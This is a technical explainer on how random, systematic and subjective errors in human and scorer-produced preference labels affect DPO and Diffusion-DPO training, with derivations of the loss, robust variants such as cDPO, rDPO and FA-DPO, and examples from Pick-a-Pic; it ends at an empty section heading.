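# Noisy preference labels in DPO training: how automatic and crowdsourced labelling go wrong

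## Preference labels in DPO and the two ways of producing them

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as the winner and the other as the loser. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to predict human preferences, then use reinforcement learning to train the generator to produce outputs with high predicted scores. Bram Wallace and colleagues later adapted DPO to text-to-image models under the name Diffusion-DPO, and other groups have since applied it to image inpainting, video and 3D generation.

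DPO does not check whether a preference label is right, so the trained model depends heavily on the labeller, which in practice is either a person or another model.

### The preference pair and the DPO loss

Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of image preferences, includes the prompt "Giant ice cream cone melting and creating a river through a city". Suppose an image model returns two pictures. Picture A shows the cone towering over a beautifully lit skyline, but there is no river. Picture B has the river, but its colours are flat and the windows are smeared. If a user clicks on B, the click creates a preference pair with B as the winner and A as the loser, but the pair doesn't record why the user chose B. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) object to this loss of information in existing datasets, where an image that is strong in some respects and weak in others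 is labelled simply as a winner or a loser.

To learn from such choices one needs an assumption that connects them to quality. DPO takes the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden score, and that the chance of one output beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

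Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two outputs for the same prompt, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their hidden scores. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores are each chosen half the time. A lead of 1 gives the better output a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. So the model already allows for the worse output being chosen sometimes, mostly when the two are similar in quality. It also assumes that all choices depend on the same scoring function, whoever makes them.

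RLHF estimates that score with a separate network. It then looks for a generator that earns high scores without straying far from the reference model, the frozen copy of the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this second problem has an exact solution, in which the best generator is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Solving that equation for the score of an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives

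$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it is a sum over all possible outputs, but it is the same for both outputs in a pair and drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula, and asking for the model that makes the recorded choices most likely, yields the DPO loss:

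$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big], \qquad m = \log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset of preference pairs, each with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to output $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for $y$. Their ratio $\rho(y)$ shows how far training has raised or lowered that probability. The constant $\beta$ sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference. The DPO margin $m$ is how much more the trained model favours the winner over the loser than the reference model does.

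At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is zero for every pair and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and the step is larger for pairs the model ranks against the label. If the label is swapped, the same step pushes the model towards the worse picture.

### From likelihoods to denoising errors

A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, so we can compute the probability of a finished response. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, and the likelihood of the whole sequence of steps is intractable.

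Diffusion-DPO puts a different quantity in its place. Take a finished image, add a known amount of noise, and have the model predict the noise. The squared gap between the true noise and the prediction is the denoising error, and a low error on an image stands in for a high likelihood. In the notation of Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, the loss for one pair is

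$$-\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\big[\,\|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l,t,c)\|^2 + \|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l,t,c)\|^2\,\big]\Big)$$

with $c$ for the prompt, $t$ for the noise level, $x_t^w$ and $x_t^l$ for the noised winner and loser, $\epsilon^w$ and $\epsilon^l$ for the noise added to each, and $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ for the predictions of the trained and the reference model. The first two terms measure how far training has changed the error on the winner, and the last two do the same for the loser with the sign reversed. The loss falls when the model gets better at denoising the winner than the reference model is. It also falls when the model gets worse at denoising the loser. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, write the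 same loss with two more factors beside $\beta$, the total number of steps and a weight that depends on the noise level.

Pham and colleagues also recast the loss as ordinary yes-or-no classification. The two images are in no particular order, and the label $z$ is 1 if the second is the winner and 0 if the first is. The trained and reference models together imply a probability that the second image wins, and the loss compares that probability with $z$. The label is therefore the only information about taste that DPO gets from a pair.

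### Labels from people: Pick-a-Pic

According to *Seeing Through Preferences* (Bansal, Srivastava and Karande, 2026), preference training of image models still relies mainly on three datasets of human choices: Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPD. Pick-a-Pic matters most here because it supplies both the human labels in much Diffusion-DPO work and the training data for the best-known automatic labeller.

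*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected preference labels through a free web application. The user writes a prompt, gets two images, and either picks one or declares a tie if they have no strong preference. After a pick, a newly generated image replaces the rejected one and the user chooses again, until the prompt changes. A winning image can therefore appear in several consecutive pairs. The team also piloted four images without ties and two images without ties, but two images with a tie option gave the best user engagement and the best agreement between raters. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, with varying settings for how strongly the prompt guides the image.

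By the time of the paper, the application had gathered 968,965 judgments from 6,394 users on 66,798 prompts, or roughly 150 judgments per user. The paper's experiments use an earlier, filtered version with 583,747 training pairs from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. Diffusion-DPO studies usually train on a larger second version, released later. Zhang and colleagues count 959,000 pairs in it, and *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) reports about 59,000 distinct prompts, so many pairs share a prompt.

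Kirstain and colleagues took several precautions against bad data:

- Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account.
- The team watched activity logs and banned people who generated sexual or otherwise unsafe content, ran several copies of the application at once, or judged implausibly fast.
- A list of forbidden phrases blocked some prompts outright.
- Each user could make at most 1,000 interactions, a ceiling that the team raised from time to time.

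These measures catch bots and people clicking at random. They do much less to catch honest users who misread an image, and Kirstain and colleagues concede that some users may have judged carelessly.

They put more weight on who the users were. They recruited volunteers through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and describe them as having a real interest in making images. In their view, paid crowd workers lack that motivation and, more importantly, do not know what the person who wrote the prompt had in mind. ImageReward instead used paid crowd workers, gave them written criteria, and collected 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts. A drawback of the volunteer design is that if only the person who wrote the prompt knows what the picture was for, nobody else can say with confidence that that person's choice was a mistake.

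The format of the data makes checking even harder. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* lists one user number per row, so each judgment comes from one person. Without a second opinion on the same pair, the data doesn't show whether nine in ten people would share that choice or reject it.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a larger collection of about 5 million votes from the Arena leaderboard, with careless voters and low-quality prompts removed. The votes were cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 models. The researchers trained their own scorer on these votes and used it alongside PickScore, which was then three years old.

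### Labels from models: scorers and model judges

A scorer is a learned model that takes a prompt and one output and returns a number for quality or fit. PickScore is the scorer that Kirstain and colleagues trained on the Pick-a-Pic choices. It has the architecture of CLIP, an earlier model for matching pictures with text. One network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, another turns the image into a list of the same length, and the score is the inner product of the two lists (multiply them entry by entry and add up), scaled by a learned constant $T$:

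$$s(x,y) = E_{\text{txt}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(y) \cdot T$$

The team started from CLIP-H, a large public version of CLIP, and continued its training on the human choices. For each pair, they converted the two scores into a predicted probability that the first image wins, $\exp s(x,y_1) / (\exp s(x,y_1) + \exp s(x,y_2))$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with PickScore's output in place of the hidden score. The target was 1 if the user had picked the first image, 0 for the second, and 0.5 for a tie, and training reduced the gap (the KL divergence) between prediction and target. The team gave less weight to pairs from heavily used prompts so that a few prompts would not dominate. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 pairs each, a little less than one pass through the data, and took under an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

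The sample code in Hugging Face's *Model Card for PickScore v1* takes two images and returns each one's probability of winning, so a labelling script still has to choose a winner for the DPO label. If the ice cream pictures score 22.1 for A and 21.3 for B, PickScore gives A a 69% chance of winning. A script that takes the higher score then records A as the winner, although the user wanted the river. With scores of 21.35 and 21.30, the chance would be 51% and the label would be the same. Kirstain and colleagues used a threshold below which PickScore's prediction counts as a tie, but the standard DPO loss does not handle ties.

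Many pipelines avoid close calls by generating more candidates. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this for inpainting, the task of filling in a masked region of a picture. For each prompt, the researchers generated 16 results from different random seeds, had a scorer rate them, and made the highest-rated result the winner and the lowest-rated the loser. They did this with nine public scorers, including PickScore, because human annotation was too expensive to scale. Language-model researchers work in much the same way. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes online DPO, in which the model being trained writes two responses and a scorer, called a reward model, picks the winner. The paper calls a reward model's verdicts "pseudo-labels" and human preferences "ground truth", although human labels can also be wrong.

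The other automatic labeller is the model judge, a general language or vision-language model that a developer prompts to choose the better of two outputs. Pham and colleagues use Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available vision-language model, as a judge. In their main experiments, it labels 3,750 pairs and people label another 1,250. A scorer rates each output on its own, so sixteen candidates need sixteen ratings, whereas a judge would need 120 comparisons to cover every pairing. But a judge needs no preference dataset of its own, and a developer can change its criteria by rewriting the instructions, while a scorer would need retraining.

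A PickScore label estimates what the users of one web application would have chosen, based on their choices on other pictures. Training on half a million pairs averages out some individual errors, but not the tastes that most of those users shared. PickScore gives the same answer every time it rates the same pair, but it has no more information than a crowd worker about what the prompt's author had in mind. It matches held-out user choices only about 70% of the time. Other scorers are also derived from human preferences; Shen and colleagues trace HPSv2, for instance, to 798,000 of them. Pham and colleagues warn of "double-dipping", where the same model or the same body of human preferences is used both to label the data and to train on it. Double-dipping is hard to avoid entirely, and they themselves chose their 5,000 training pairs by PickScore and report results in PickScore, although they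 repeated the main comparison on randomly chosen pairs.

Labels from either source can fail in three ways. Random error has no consistent direction, as when a tired user clicks on the wrong picture. Systematic bias pushes labels in the same direction whenever a certain feature is present, so collecting more labels from the same source does not remove it. In Pham and colleagues' comparison, for example, Qwen2.5-VL tended to give less weight than people do to requests for photorealism such as "8k". Subjective disagreement arises when people judge correctly by their own taste and still choose differently. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, showed 25 people a Pick-a-Pic pair for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat", and 18 preferred the image that the dataset records as the loser.

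## Theory: what random, systematic and divided labels do to the DPO loss

A wrong label reaches the model through the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step. Write $u = \beta m$ for the scaled margin, the DPO margin multiplied by $\beta$. Differentiating the loss $-\log\sigma(u)$ for a single pair gives a step in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

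The bracket raises the probability of the recorded winner and lowers that of the recorded loser. The pair's weight, $\sigma(-u)$, is the probability that the model in training currently gives to the opposite label, and it starts at 0.5 for every pair.

Suppose that after some training, the ice cream pair has a scaled margin of 2 in favour of the picture with the river, which the user wanted. A correct label now has a weight of $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$. A flipped label swaps winner and loser, so the margin becomes −2 and the weight 0.88. At a margin of $u$, the flipped label's weight is $e^u$ times the correct label's, or about 7 times at a margin of 2 and 20 times at a margin of 3. The better the model has learned a comparison, the more weight a mislabelled example of it gets. With clean data this weighting is useful, because it concentrates training on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.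 But a wrong label on an easy pair can produce the same negative margin as a right label on a hard pair, and the loss then gives both the same weight.

Ties cause a milder version of the problem. If neither output is better, the right margin is zero, but a forced choice still pushes the model towards one of them. *PLC-DPO* (2026) therefore sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied before training on them.

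*Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) derives a gradient with the same sigmoid weight for rectified-flow image models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. Each training step in Diffusion-DPO uses one noise level, so a mislabelled image pair can have little weight at one level and a lot at another. *α-DPO*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, shows that DPO minimises the forward KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions, and uses this to explain DPO's sensitivity to wrong labels. To keep this divergence low, a model has to cover everything in the data, including the mistakes. The loss on a flipped pair therefore keeps growing, almost in proportion to the margin.

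### Random flips

Let $p$ be the probability that a careful user prefers the better output, and let $\varepsilon$ be the flip rate, the same for every pair. The better output can end up as the recorded winner in two ways: the user prefers it and the label survives, or the user prefers the other one and the label flips. The observed probability is therefore

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

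With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Over many such labels the average loss is $-q\log\sigma(u) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-u)$, and its minimum lies at $u = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds of the observed label. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses this result to show how noise shifts the target. Here the target falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The order of the two outputs survives, because

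$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

and the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ stays positive for any flip rate below one half. The model still learns to favour the better picture, only less strongly.

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tracks the margin during training in the simple case where one output is always better. With clean labels, the margin grows without limit. With flips, it settles at $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is a scaled margin of 1.39. A correct label then has a weight of 0.2 and a flipped label 0.8, so four correct labels balance one flipped label. The paper describes the noise as an implicit regularizer because it keeps the model from becoming overconfident. In IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, the margin settles at a finite value even on clean labels. Flips multiply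 that value by $1-2\varepsilon$ but don't change the speed of convergence.

These calculations average over many labels for the same comparison. When each pair has only one vote, as in Pick-a-Pic, the averaging has to happen across similar pairs, through the model's shared parameters. A model that trains long enough to memorise individual pairs will also memorise the flipped labels.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, avoid that problem by studying training that stops after a limited number of steps, as most fine-tuning does. Their theorem covers DPO, IPO and related losses. It supposes that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere, one for each correct answer, and it bounds the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks wrongly. If the clusters are tight and far apart,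 that share stays close to zero as long as

$$\varepsilon \le \tfrac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of training pairs and $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. If they are loose, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$. By that factor, a flip rate of 0.2 calls for about 2.8 times as many pairs as clean labels would, and a flip rate of 0.4 for 25 times as many. Close to one half, the error rises in a nearly straight line towards the 50% of a coin toss.

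The theorem also covers labels that are uncertain rather than mistaken, which are more likely to be flipped when the two outputs are closer in quality. The probability of a flip never exceeds 50%, so the order again stays the same.

The distance between the clusters depends on the model as well as the data. For one set of statements from Anthropic's evaluation data, Im and Li measured a distance of 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in its instruction-tuned version. Robustness to flips rose in the same order. The same flip rate may therefore ruin training for one model and do little harm to another, which matters when comparing experiments that flip labels on purpose.

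### Conservative and robust DPO

A developer who knows the flip rate can write it into the loss. The most direct way is to compute the probability of the observed label, flips included, and minimise $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(u) + \varepsilon\sigma(-u)]$. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses something simpler. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive it from the direct version with Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The result is an upper bound on the direct loss:

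$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u)$$

Label smoothing gives the recorded winner a target probability of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1. The weight of a pair becomes $\sigma(-u) - \varepsilon$, which reaches zero when the margin $u$ equals $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, so no single label, right or wrong, can push the margin beyond that point.

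Conservative DPO doesn't recover the clean target, however. The flips have already reduced the target from 0.9 to 0.74, and smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ applies the same shrinkage again, giving 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644, or log-odds of 0.59. The method limits overconfidence, but the model also learns less from the good labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss whose average over the possible flips equals the clean loss. Write $\ell(u) = -\log\sigma(u)$ for the loss on the observed label and $\ell(-u)$ for the loss on the swapped label, and look for multipliers $a$ and $b$ such that $a\,\ell(u) + b\,\ell(-u)$ has the right average. The clean loss must come out with a coefficient of 1 and the swapped loss must cancel:

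$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\,b = 1, \qquad \varepsilon\,a + (1-\varepsilon)\,b = 0$$

Solving the two equations gives robust DPO (rDPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The robust DPO loss removes the bias, since its effective target is $\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which for the running example is 0.54/0.6 = 0.9, the original value. But it increases the variance. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models and under good coverage of the data, that the error is at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, with $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs. Keeping this bound the same as without noise therefore takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, the same factor as in Im and Li's result.

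Both cDPO and rDPO need a single number for the flip rate, and a bad guess can do much more harm in rDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the rate is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation. Suppose the true rate is 0.2 and the correct target is 0.90. In rDPO, a guess of 0.1 gives a target of 0.80, which is too low but usable. A guess of 0.3 gives 0.44/0.4 = 1.10, which is too high to be a probability, so the loss has no minimum and the margin grows without limit. In cDPO, too high a guess only flattens the target further.

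Even with the correct noise rate $\varepsilon$, the weight of a pair in rDPO is $\sigma(-u) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which never falls to zero. If a pair occurs only once, training therefore keeps increasing $u$ unless similar pairs with the opposite label counteract it. This makes rDPO risky for datasets with one vote per pair.

### Errors that lean one way

Suppose a labeller handles most pairs well, but 70% of the time it prefers a polished picture that ignores part of the prompt to a plainer one that follows it. For these pairs, the right picture wins with a probability of only 0.3, so the DPO target is $\log(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$, when it should be positive.

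More labels make this worse. A single label is right 30% of the time, the majority of eleven independent labels is right 8% of the time, and the majority of a hundred is almost never right. A larger dataset gives a better estimate of the labeller's habit, not of the preference the developer wanted to measure. A scorer such as PickScore always gives the same label to a given pair, so the 70% is the share of pairs it labels wrongly rather than a share of repeated votes. A model that treats such pairs alike still ends up with the same negative target.

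The two corrections cannot repair this. cDPO multiplies $q - \frac12$ by $1-2\varepsilon$, and rDPO divides it by the same amount. For any flip rate below one half, both operations keep the sign, so a target on the wrong side of one half stays there. Suppose the glossy pairs make up a tenth of the data and the labeller errs on 5% of the rest. The average error rate is then 11.5%. With $\varepsilon$ set to that rate, rDPO raises the probability of the wrong glossy picture from 0.70 to 0.76. It also raises the target for ordinary pairs from 0.95 to 1.08, which is not a valid probability. A flip rate above one half would reverse the targets for the glossy pairs, but also for every other pair in the dataset.

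Im and Li remark that their theorem extends to flip chances that vary from pair to pair, with the average in place of $\varepsilon$. That is reasonable in their setting, which has two clusters with more correct labels than flipped ones in each. An average of 11.5% would easily pass the test, but a model able to recognise glossy pairs as a separate kind would still get most of that tenth wrong. Whether DPO can tolerate a labeller's errors therefore depends on where they fall as well as on the labeller's overall accuracy.

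Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, give a formula for the damage. They let the flip probability $\eta(z)$ depend on the pair $z$ and subtract the clean gradient from the noisy one:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(z)\,\big(\nabla\ell(-z) - \nabla\ell(z)\big)\big]$$

where $-z$ is the same pair with the label swapped. For the DPO loss the two sigmoid weights add up to 1, and the expression simplifies to $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(z)\,\nabla m(z)]$. Each pair contributes its flip probability times the direction in which its margin responds to training. If the flips gather on pairs with something in common, their contributions point the same way and add up. This is an expectation, so a larger sample estimates it more precisely without making it smaller. Zhu and colleagues conclude that pairs with both a high flip probability and a large gradient do the most harm, and their method gives such material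 less weight.

### A separate flip chance for every pair

If one flip rate is too crude, the obvious step is to let it vary. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, do this in a method called flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). They picture labelling in two stages: the annotator forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and then something external, such as distraction, flips the label with a probability $\varepsilon_x$ that depends on the pair. The loss is the direct likelihood from before with $\varepsilon_x$ in place of a constant:

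$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p_\theta + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p_\theta)\big], \qquad p_\theta = \sigma(u)$$

Differentiating with respect to $u$ gives the weight of a pair:

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p_\theta}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p_\theta + \varepsilon_x}\,(1-p_\theta)$$

The last factor is the ordinary DPO weight. The fraction in front shrinks this weight most when the model strongly disagrees with the label. At $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$ the pair has no effect on training, and above 0.5 the update reverses, so the model trains on the opposite label. For the glossy pairs, an estimate of 0.7 would make the model learn the correct order.

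The table compares the four losses on a pair that the model already ranks correctly with a scaled margin of 2, at a flip rate of 0.2. The last column combines the other two, weighted 80 to 20, assuming one output is truly always better. A negative value means the average step reduces the model's preference for the better output.

| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Average push towards the better output |
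|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| Robust DPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.12 |
| FA-DPO | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

Robust DPO gives the same average push as clean data, 0.12, but its individual steps are large and go in opposite directions. FA-DPO takes small steps that still go in the right direction on average.

When $\varepsilon$ is the same for every pair, FA-DPO is the direct likelihood loss that Chowdhury and colleagues reject as biased. Xu and colleagues prove that it has its minimum at the same point as the clean loss. The two claims are compatible because noise changes the average value of the loss but not the location of its minimum.

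The proof assumes the flip probabilities are known, and estimating them is the hard part. Xu and colleagues do this with a logistic regression on the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the model, and the scores that DPO implies for them. In a simulation where a similar logistic model generated the flips, the estimated probabilities had a correlation of 0.935 with the true ones. Real labelling errors may not follow a logistic model, and image pairs would need different features.

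A more basic problem is that the labels determine only $q$, and many combinations of $p$ and $\varepsilon_x$ produce the same $q$. If the glossy picture wins 70% of the time, people may prefer it 70% of the time, with no labels flipped. They may also always prefer it, with 30% of the labels flipped, or never prefer it, with 70% flipped. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimate of the flip probabilities converges if the generator already predicts the true preferences, but the guarantee for the generator in turn requires the flip probabilities to be correct.

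*Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a reliability for each annotator, alternating between estimating how likely each label is to be correct and updating the model and the reliabilities. The proof that the reliabilities converge to their true values also assumes a perfectly calibrated model. Pick-a-Pic includes user IDs, so the method could be applied to its human labels. With PickScore as the only labeller, there is just one reliability to estimate, which amounts to a single flip rate again. Because the label estimates depend on the model being trained on those labels, avoiding circularity requires outside information. Pham and colleagues get it from a modest set of human labels, which they use to correct a model judge.

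### When people simply disagree

In the test by Zhang and colleagues, 18 of 25 people, or 72%, preferred the same picture of the girl who used to be a cat. If many people label this pair and split the same way, the DPO loss is lowest at a scaled margin of $\log(0.72/0.28) = 0.94$. The target would be the same if everyone agreed and 28% of the labels were flipped, or if 90% preferred that picture and 22.5% of the labels were flipped. Cao and colleagues argue that, for an algorithm that learns one collective preference, structured disagreement is "functionally equivalent to noise". This is true of the loss itself, but the difference matters once someone applies a correction. Robust DPO with a flip rate of 0.28 would treat the seven dissenters' labels as mistakes and push the target towards certainty, although those people may have judged well by their own taste.

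Even without a correction, DPO tends to under-represent the minority's preference. At the optimum, it multiplies the reference model's ratio of the two outputs' probabilities by $e^{u/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that produces both pictures equally often, the trained model would produce the majority's favourite 72% of the time, matching the votes. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 12,600 to 1, and the model almost never produces the minority's picture. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) describes how opposed labels on one pair offset each other in the loss during training. In its experiments with two small language models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, DPO learned the minority preferences poorly.

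Human votes are noisy but preserve the split between majority and minority, whereas an automatic labeller can remove the minority's preference before training starts. Even if PickScore correctly gives the majority's picture a 72% chance of being preferred, a script that records only which picture scored higher labels the pair as if the vote were unanimous, and the DPO loss then has no finite target.

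Pooling can produce stranger results when there are more than two outputs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the learned score, such as who the person is. The paper proves that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to pooled choices ranks the outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by its average chance of beating the others. This happens because, at the best fit, each output's total predicted wins must equal its actual wins, and a higher score always means more predicted wins.

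Suppose sixty per cent of users rank three pictures A, B, C, and the other forty per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Picture | Chance of beating the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.60 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.70 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.20 |

Picture A is the first choice of most users and beats both B and C head to head, yet the fitted scores put B on top. A would win if the comparisons left out C, which nobody ranks first, so the choice of alternatives affects which picture the model learns to favour. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters can also exploit the rule. If A's supporters falsely put B last, B's count drops to 0.40 and A wins.

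The theorem applies only loosely to DPO, which fits the same Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every pair of alternatives is equally likely to be compared and that the learned score can take any value for each alternative. Pick-a-Pic departs from the first assumption by keeping the winning image on screen for the next comparison, and pipelines that compare only the best and worst of sixteen candidates depart from it further.

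The Borda count also doesn't account for how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but does great harm to the students who need the grant.

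### Several qualities in one label

A single person can be of two minds as well. The user who chose the ice cream picture with the river accepted flat colours and smeared windows along with it. Liu and colleagues argue that this squeezing of several qualities into one label gives Diffusion-DPO conflicting gradients. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, set out a version of the argument in formulas. They write the hidden score as a weighted sum over qualities,

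$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)$$

and look at pairs where the winner has the higher total but a lower $r_j$ for some quality $j$. If the river picture leads by 2 on fidelity to the prompt and trails by 1 on looks, with equal weights, its total lead is 1 and it should win 73% of the time. The label is correct. But the DPO step raises the probability of the whole picture, smeared windows included, so as far as looks are concerned this pair has a flipped label.

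Suppose that a share $c$ of the pairs are conflicting and push the model toward worse looks by an amount $s$, while the rest push it toward better looks by the same amount. The average push is $(1-2c)\,s$, the same shrinkage that random flips cause, and the variance is $4c(1-c)\,s^2$. With $c = 0.3$, the average push is $0.4s$ and the standard deviation is $0.92s$, more than twice as large, so looks improve slowly and erratically. If more than half of the pairs are conflicting, looks get worse.

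Jang and colleagues write that the loss forces the model to unlearn good features of the losing image, which describes a single training step better than it describes the end of training. The seriousness of the problem depends on whether users weigh the qualities in the same way. If they do, one total score is enough, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Other pairs, in which both pictures have the river and only one has smeared windows, will teach the model that smears are bad. Training then needs more data and is less stable, but its target remains correct. If some users care mostly about matching the prompt and others mostly about looks, no single set of weights fits them all, which is the pooling problem again. Jang and colleagues avoid the single total by giving the model an extra input that lists, for each quality, whether the preferred image won, lost or tied.

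It is hard to say how many pairs conflict in this way. Semi-DPO, a method from Liu and colleagues, treats a Pick-a-Pic pair as clean only if five scorers all agree with the human label. This leaves 176,999 of 851,293 pairs, about 21%, and the method relabels the rest. But the other 79% are not all conflicts. Five independent scorers that each matched human choices 70% of the time would all agree with the label on only 17% of pairs, even if every picture had just one quality to judge. Real scorers share training data and make some of the same mistakes, so they should all agree more often than that, but scorer error could still explain much of the disagreement.

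## Agreement studies: how reliable crowdsourced preference labels are

Semi-DPO's count of unanimous pairs doesn't separate users' mistakes from scorers' mistakes. Showing a pair to other people checks the label more directly, and Zhang and colleagues discuss two such pairs from Pick-a-Pic. In the first, for the prompt "Dramatic image of the titanic sinking into a glass of water", the picture labelled the loser is plainly the better image and fits the prompt better. They treat the label as a simple mistake, of the kind caused by laziness or misunderstanding the task. In the second, the pair with the girl who used to be a cat, 18 of 25 people preferred the picture labelled the loser.

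Zhang and colleagues count the second label as a niche taste. If 28% of people prefer the recorded winner, a randomly chosen user will give this label 28% of the time without making a mistake. But the 25 answers are compatible with a true majority of anywhere from 52% to 86%. Both pairs were also hand-picked as illustrations, so they show that mistakes and minority tastes occur in Pick-a-Pic, but not how often. Outsiders also don't know what picture the user had in mind, which probably helps explain why the human experts in a test by Kirstain and colleagues predicted users' choices with only 68.0% accuracy.

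### What ties record

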